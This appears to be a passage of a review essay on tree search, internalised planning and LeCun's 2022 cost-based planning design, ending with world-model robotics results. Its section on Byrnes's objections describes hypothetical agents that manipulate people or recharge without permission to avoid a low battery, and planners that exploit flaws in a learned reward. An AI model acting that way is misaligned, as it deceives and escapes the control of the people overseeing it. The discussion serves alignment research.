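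DeepSearch raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 61.70% to 62.95% in 330 GPU hours. Continuing ordinary training for 1,883 GPU hours reached only 62.02%. The gain is small, and it depended on changes to the search and to the way the model learned from it. A version with basic MCTS scored 60.27%, lower than the model it started from.

Part of the difficulty is that a tree distorts the training data. Suppose a search produces one first half of a solution and three different second halves. If training counts every step equally, the second half gets three times its proper weight. Lu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *OPTS-TTPO*, correct this by giving each continuation a third of the weight. In their test with 15 extra continuations, the error in the direction of the training update rose from 0.13 to 0.49 without the correction and stayed near 0.13 with it. Their full method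 also chooses where to branch after seeing earlier results, which brings back some bias that they accept in exchange for finding rare good solutions more often.

Lu and colleagues trained four Qwen3 language models this way and tested them without search. Their average accuracy was 0.72 to 2.32 percentage points higher than with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, for the same number of training attempts. The models therefore kept some of the benefit of search after it was removed.

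When Lu and colleagues ran the search on a model already trained with it, longer searches still improved the results overall, so the model had not learned to do without search entirely. AlphaProof shows more clearly that training can reduce the need for search without removing it. As training progressed, the program needed far fewer simulations to solve a given share of problems. The final version solved about 30% of past IMO problems with only 300 simulations, which earlier versions could not do with vastly more, but it still gained from longer searches.

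We can't tell from these improvements whether the models learned to search internally. DeepSearch trains on individual paths through its trees, so a model can improve just by becoming more likely to write a good step on the first try. Schultz and colleagues trained MAV on whole trees, including moves that turned out badly, which directly teaches a model to compare options. Researchers could test what a reasoning model learns from search-based training by checking whether it then tries more alternatives in its text, or whether its activations contain more information about later steps.

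### What internalisation can lose

Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, give a strict definition of a network absorbing a slower procedure. Let h be a network with one setting of its weights, and let P(h) be a procedure that calls h, perhaps many times, without changing those weights. A network h′ of the same design but with different weights internalises P(h) if

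h′(x) = P(h)(x) for every input x

and h′ always takes less time. P could be MCTS, or it could be the model writing out its reasoning before answering. Tsilivis and colleagues mention AlphaGo Zero as an example of the general idea, but its network falls well short of the strict definition, since it plays much worse without search.

Their experiments used a simple kind of counter. A counter modulo 7 starts at a number from 0 to 6, adds each new input and keeps the remainder after division by 7. Starting at 3 with inputs 5, 6 and 2, it goes to 1, then 0, then 2. Tsilivis and colleagues first trained small transformers to write every one of these intermediate numbers, then removed these steps one at a time until the networks had to give the final number immediately. The sequences had 15, 20 or 25 inputs.

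Networks trained from the start to give only the final number failed, while those that wrote every step succeeded, including on unfamiliar inputs. Gradually removing the steps often produced networks that answered immediately and accurately on inputs like those in training, but these networks were much less likely to be accurate on unfamiliar inputs. In two runs that the paper follows in detail, accuracy on unfamiliar inputs fell as more steps were removed.

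The unfamiliar sequences had unusually high or low totals, which suggests that the networks failed because they had learned a shortcut. A network can skip the intermediate steps by adding up all the inputs and finding the remainder once. With 25 inputs drawn evenly from 0 to 6, the total lies between 55 and 95 about 95% of the time, so a network could learn the right remainders for that range and fail outside it. The written procedure takes the remainder at each step, so its running total never exceeds 12. Even single-layer networks sometimes internalised the task, and extra width helped more than extra depth. Both findings are consistent with a shortcut of this kind, because a network that had moved the 25 steps into its layers would have needed many more layers.

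The loss is not inevitable, because Tsilivis and colleagues also prove that a simplified one-layer transformer can internalise a different task exactly, for every possible input. The task is to tell whether the number of ones in certain hidden positions of a string is odd. But they fixed part of the network in advance to suit this task, and they think this explains why the decline seen in the experiments does not appear in the theorem.

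Counting involves no choice between options, so these experiments are about internalising a calculation, not a search. If the same thing happens with search, a network that has internalised MCTS could match it in familiar positions but fail in unfamiliar ones, where MCTS would still compare the available moves. The network would also leave no record of the options it considered.

### Where hand-written search still competes

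Theorem proving still used tree search as of May 2026. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a system that combines informal reasoning with guided proof search in Lean and reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IMO problems. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes pairing a trained network with a search that tries possible steps and backtracks when they fail. Lean makes this practical because it defines what counts as a step and can check with certainty whether a proof is complete.

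In early 2025, R1 showed that a general-purpose language model could reason competitively without tree search. Hubert and colleagues cite it with OpenAI's o1 as evidence that more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning both improve results. It is harder to tell what the leading general-purpose models of late 2026 do, because a user who sees the final answer and perhaps some of the reasoning cannot know whether a hidden program generated several attempts and chose between them. A model can also benefit from tree search in training and then answer without it, as research such as *OPTS-TTPO* (September 2026) shows.

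The disadvantages of the 2019 proposal therefore depend on the task. In formal mathematics, some of the strongest published systems include hand-written search, so using it need not reduce performance. But even there it does not replace learned reasoning, since Aristotle's language model also reasons informally. In open-ended work, a developer who insisted on hand-written search would have to solve the problems that DeepSeek could not, while competitors could train their models to write longer reasoning. The developer would also need a way to score every partial answer, and Schultz and colleagues consider how to design good value functions for general conversation an open question.

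## LeCun's proposal: planning against a hand-written cost

Outside games and formal proofs, a search seldom has exact rules to determine whether a result is good. Programmers could write part of the objective themselves, as well as the search. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, outlined such a design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), a position paper on how machines might learn to plan in the physical world. The search in his design would try to minimise a cost that training cannot change, whereas AlphaZero's search aims for positions that a learned network scores highly.

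### How the system would choose an action

Four modules do most of the work:

- The perception module turns what the sensors detect into a representation of the current state, s, which is a large set of numbers.
- The world model takes a state and a possible action, and predicts the next state.
- The cost module gives each state a single number, its cost. One part, the intrinsic cost, is fixed. The other, the critic, learns to predict the intrinsic cost of later states.
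- The actor looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost.

A short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a module called the configurator prepares the others for each task. The cost of a state is

C(s) = Σ u · IC(s) + Σ v · TC(s)

where each IC is one term of the intrinsic cost, such as a penalty for overheating, and each TC is one term of the trainable critic. The configurator sets the weights u and v, which determine how much each term counts.

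To plan, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the states that would follow, and the cost module adds up their costs. The actor then changes the sequence to lower the total, and repeats this until it finds a good plan. It carries out only the first action or first few, observes the result and plans again. Engineers call this model-predictive control and have used it for decades, though usually with a model and cost they wrote themselves.

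Because every module is differentiable, the actor can improve a plan by using gradient descent to adjust the actions, while the network's weights stay fixed. This works poorly if the actions are discrete or if a tiny change in an action can cause a sudden jump in cost. For those cases, LeCun suggests other methods, including Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS).

Like AlphaZero's value network, the critic estimates what will happen after the plan ends. In the simplest version, the system trains the critic by taking a past state from memory and reducing the squared difference between the critic's prediction for that state and the intrinsic cost recorded some time later.

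### Guardrails as costs

LeCun insists that the intrinsic cost must not change, to prevent an "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". He suggests terms for physical damage, low battery and dangerous heat, and social terms that make human company rewarding and human pain unpleasant. He also mentions terms that act as safety guardrails. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives violating "hard-coded behavioral constraints" as an example of what the intrinsic cost would penalise.

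LeCun argues that the system would be controllable because it acts by searching for low-cost plans, and a plan that breaks a guardrail should have a higher cost than a safer one. He also thinks that writing an objective is much simpler than programming each behaviour, and more robust, because the agent can find another way to meet the objective when conditions change.

Suppose a kitchen robot is carrying a hot pan. Its cost is 1 for every second the job takes, plus 5 for every second it spends within a metre of a person. A direct route takes 4 seconds, 2 of them within a metre of someone, for a total cost of 14. A detour takes 9 seconds and keeps clear of everyone, for a total of 9, so the robot takes the detour. If a closed door lengthens the detour to 20 seconds, the robot takes the direct route past the person. When a guardrail is only one term in a sum, the planner will violate it if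 the alternatives have a higher total cost. Programmers can raise the penalty, but a robot with an enormous penalty might not move at all in a busy kitchen.

The guardrail also applies to predicted states, so if the world model fails to predict that someone will step into the robot's path, the direct route gets no penalty. MuZero's learned model has the same weakness, but a robot's mistakes can hurt people.

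Another difficulty is that the configurator can change the weights. If it reduced the penalty in the example from 5 to 2, the direct route would have a total cost of 8 and the robot would take it even with the door open, although the formula for closeness had stayed the same. LeCun recognises this problem and suggests allowing only simple adjustments to the intrinsic cost, with more freedom to adjust the critic. But the configurator also has to break tasks into subgoals, and he leaves open how it would learn this. A learned module that chooses subgoals is choosing what the planner minimises, so part of the objective is learned rather than hand-written. The module might also have to plan to choose subgoals well.

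### A policy trained on the planner's results

Planning is slow, and the proposed agent has only one world model, so it can plan for only one task at a time. LeCun therefore adds a policy module, which maps a state directly to an action. He calls planning "Mode-2" and acting from the policy module alone "Mode-1", after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's slow and fast systems of thought. The agent trains the policy module by running the planner and adjusting the module so that its action is closer to the planner's. The trained module can then choose actions by itself or give the planner an initial plan to improve.

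This brings back the incentive in AlphaZero's training, where the network scores better if it can compute internally what the search would choose. LeCun describes the policy module as purely reactive in that it does not call the world model, but nothing in the training prevents its own layers from looking ahead, as those of Leela's network do. The incentive may be weaker if, as LeCun suggests, an agent has several policy modules that each specialise in a few tasks. In the toy model from 2019, training on a narrow range of tasks makes internal search less worthwhile.

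Mode-1 also removes the guardrails at the moment of action, because the policy runs without the cost module. It avoids hot pans and people only as far as it has learned to from earlier plans. Rare situations contribute little to its average training error, even if the guardrails are meant for those situations. Using the policy only to initialise the planner would avoid this problem but lose much of the time saved.

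The world model would benefit less from searching internally than MuZero's dynamics function would, because it is trained mainly to predict the next state, while MuZero's model also has to predict which moves a search will favour. However, predicting people well requires the world model to predict the results of their planning, and the critic has to predict costs that depend on the agent's own future actions.

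### Byrnes's objections

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the design could lead to controllable AI only if someone works out what to put in the intrinsic cost. LeCun's paper gives a few sentences of suggestions, which Byrnes thinks would probably produce an agent that seeks power and deceives people.

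Byrnes begins with the cost terms for hunger, pain and curiosity. Suppose the cost rises when the battery runs low, and the agent predicts that people might not recharge it. It could lower its predicted cost by sweet-talking them, or by getting into a position to recharge without permission. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and control over their situation. He thinks removing these three terms would not be enough, because curiosity may be essential for learning, and a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell creates similar incentives.

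LeCun's general answer to such fears, in an article he co-wrote for *Scientific American*, is that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. He also tends to treat AI safety as an engineering problem, like making aircraft safe. The first argument does not answer Byrnes, because the agent with the low battery has no drive to dominate and needs only a reason to stay charged. The comparison with aircraft is more relevant, since engineers could test the agent and add a penalty for manipulating people, though they would have to work out how to write that penalty.

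Social terms are hard to write by hand because nobody can write a formula for human joy. Byrnes guesses that programmers might instead have people watch video recorded by the robot and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is joyful or in pain. The programmers would then train a network to predict a weighted average of the ratings, freeze its weights and install it in the intrinsic cost. That part of the supposedly hand-written cost would be a learned objective. Freezing the weights would prevent drift but also preserve any errors in the network.

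Byrnes gives the example of an agent that straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin so that they constantly thank it. The network might wrongly give this scene excellent scores for company, joy and praise. Or the agent might discover that videos with certain odd textures score even higher than real people. The planner's search would tend to find such errors, as KataGo's adversary did.

One reader objected that the intrinsic cost would receive the system's representation of the world, not raw video. Byrnes accepted that this might reduce the problem but thought it could make labelling harder. For instance, if someone feels physically well but is distressed, the right label might depend on which of the two the representation emphasises.

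Even with a perfect intrinsic cost, the critic could still be wrong, because it learns from past experience and has to evaluate plans unlike any in that experience. If it wrongly predicts a low cost for a strange plan, the planner will favour that plan. Byrnes calls this an inner alignment problem and errors in the intrinsic cost an outer alignment problem. He uses "inner alignment" more broadly than Hubinger and colleagues do, since he applies it to a critic that need not search for anything. The fixed cost provides a reliable target for correcting the critic, but only after the agent has carried out the plan, which may be too late.

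Byrnes thinks the world model in this type of system is unlikely to contain a hidden planner, and that developers could guard against one. He worries mainly that the planner the programmers built will work as designed towards a bad objective. Building in the search does nothing to prevent that. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), a reply to Byrnes, proposes changes to the architecture to address his objections.

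### Changing the target of the search

A separate planner might make a bad objective easier to replace. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth (2022) proposed a strategy he called "Just Retarget the Search". Researchers would find the system's search process and its internal concept for something they want, such as what the user intends, then set that concept as the search's target. He was writing about learned search, so the strategy assumes that training produces a general-purpose search and that the system "ends up with an internal concept" for the intended target.

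Programmers who write a planner by hand know where the search is and where it gets its target, so the first assumption is unnecessary. Byrnes likewise thinks it matters that the world model and the critic are separate and labelled, even if nobody can interpret the numbers inside either one. Retargeting the search still requires more than changing one line of code.

The learned parts that guide the search have to suit the new target. One commenter on Wentworth's post gave the example of Stockfish. Its search could just as easily maximise the number of pawns it ever has, but its evaluation and tables of endgame results are suited to winning, so it would search for pawns slowly and badly. Wentworth replied that many heuristics depend on the environment and not on the goal. In a maze, straight-line distance is a useful guide to any destination.

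LeCun's design keeps knowledge of how the world works fairly separate from knowledge of the target. The world model would remain useful after a change of target, but the critic would still predict the old cost and the policy would still propose actions that lowered it. If the planner looked five steps ahead and relied on the critic after that, it would pursue the new target for five steps and the old one from then on. Programmers could apply the new cost to states in the memory and retrain the critic on the results. But the agent collected those states while pursuing the old target, so they may be of little use for learning good ways to reach the new one.

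The world model also has to represent the target. A hand-written rule can read a robot's battery level directly, but no sensor measures whether the user agrees to something. The model may not have that concept at all at the start of training. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* warns that a model's concepts for what people care about could be very fuzzy, and *Alignment Targets and the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* argues that alignment takes less effort the closer a model's concepts are to human ones.

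LeCun's preferred kind of world model, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), makes this harder in one way. A JEPA predicts the representation of a future scene without reconstructing its pixels, so it can ignore unpredictable details such as flickering light, but it might also discard something that a guardrail needs. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) notes that the numbers in such a representation are opaque to any later component that does not learn, and a hand-written cost does not learn.

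The representation may also change. In the comments on his post, Byrnes asked how an intrinsic cost could stay fixed if the world model that supplies its input keeps learning. If the 40th number in that input stands for heat today and something else next month, a rule that penalises it will penalise the wrong thing. A reader suggested updating the world model very slowly, so that its high-level concepts perhaps change little over five years. That would keep the cost penalising the right thing but limit what the agent could learn.

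### What researchers had built by late 2026

Researchers have built the planner and the world model, and they routinely change the search's target. They give the robot a picture of the result they want, and the system converts it into a representation, z. The planner then looks for actions whose predicted final state is as close as possible to z. Researchers can change the target by supplying a new picture, without further training.

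Meta's V-JEPA 2 planned this way in 2025. According to *From Generation to Simulation*, the model learned from over a million hours of internet video and 62 hours of robot data, and could then handle objects with a Franka robot arm without any data from that robot. Planning took about 16 seconds per action, compared with about 4 minutes for a model that generated pixels. At that speed, a task of 100 actions would still require about 27 minutes of planning.

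In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of size by training such world models with between 22 million and 8 billion weights. They used 15,022 hours of video from 23 public datasets, covering 12 types of robot. The planner uses the cross-entropy method, which tries many random action sequences, keeps those that end closest to the goal, samples similar ones and repeats.

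In over 50,000 test episodes on two robot platforms, planning improved with training compute, and a model's prediction error was a good predictor of how well its planning worked. The tasks ranged from reaching and pushing objects in simulation to grasping, lifting and moving them with a real Franka arm. Some simulated tasks could not be solved by simply moving closer to the goal at each step. Of these, only models with at least 2 billion weights could solve the ones that involved handling objects. Smaller models often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object.

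RoboJEPA is much simpler than LeCun's proposal:

| Part | LeCun's 2022 proposal | RoboJEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Hand-written | Hand-written |
| World model | Learned | Learned |
| Perception | Learned | Learned beforehand, then frozen |
| Immediate cost | Fixed terms, including guardrails | Distance from the goal picture's representation |
| Later costs | Learned critic | None |
| Policy | Learned from the planner | None; the planner starts from random actions |

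Without a policy module, RoboJEPA has no network that learns to imitate the planner. Freezing perception also keeps the meaning of the target fixed while the world model trains. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026), for example, plans with whole skills instead of single movements and loses this advantage because it trains perception and prediction together.

The results do not test LeCun's claim about guardrails, because RoboJEPA's cost contains none. The cost measures only how close the final predicted state is to the goal, so a plan that knocks over a glass on the way incurs no penalty unless the damage shows at the end. A picture is also a crude way to specify a goal, because it includes irrelevant details such as the position of a lamp and cannot show how hard the robot should grip.

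Adding guardrails would probably require a different kind of prediction. RoboJEPA predicts one future for each plan, and its training minimises the absolute error. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a person steps in front of the robot, and one number in the representation is 1 if that happens and 0 otherwise. Predicting m gives an average error of 0.3 × (1 − m) + 0.7 × m, which is lowest when m is 0, so the prediction would give the planner no indication of the danger. In LeCun's proposal, the world model can predict several possible futures, so that the planner can minimise risk as well as average cost.

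Slow planning also gives developers a reason to bring back learned policies. *LePlanner* (2026) proposes an amortised controller for world models, and *LeWAM* (2026) combines a network that generates actions with gradient-based planning. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) favours models that output actions directly, with no separate planning procedure. If these methods succeed, robots may keep the world model but depend less on the hand-written search.

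LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs to develop world models. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* (2026) reported in March that the company had raised $1.03 billion but did not yet have a product or research result of its own. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said that the project "starts with fundamental research" and that AMI Labs was not a typical start-up that could release a product in three months. In June, Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that new preprints from LeCun's circle showed that current models are brittle. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, said that in September the company's head of world models, Michael Rabbat, described it as in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss product plans.
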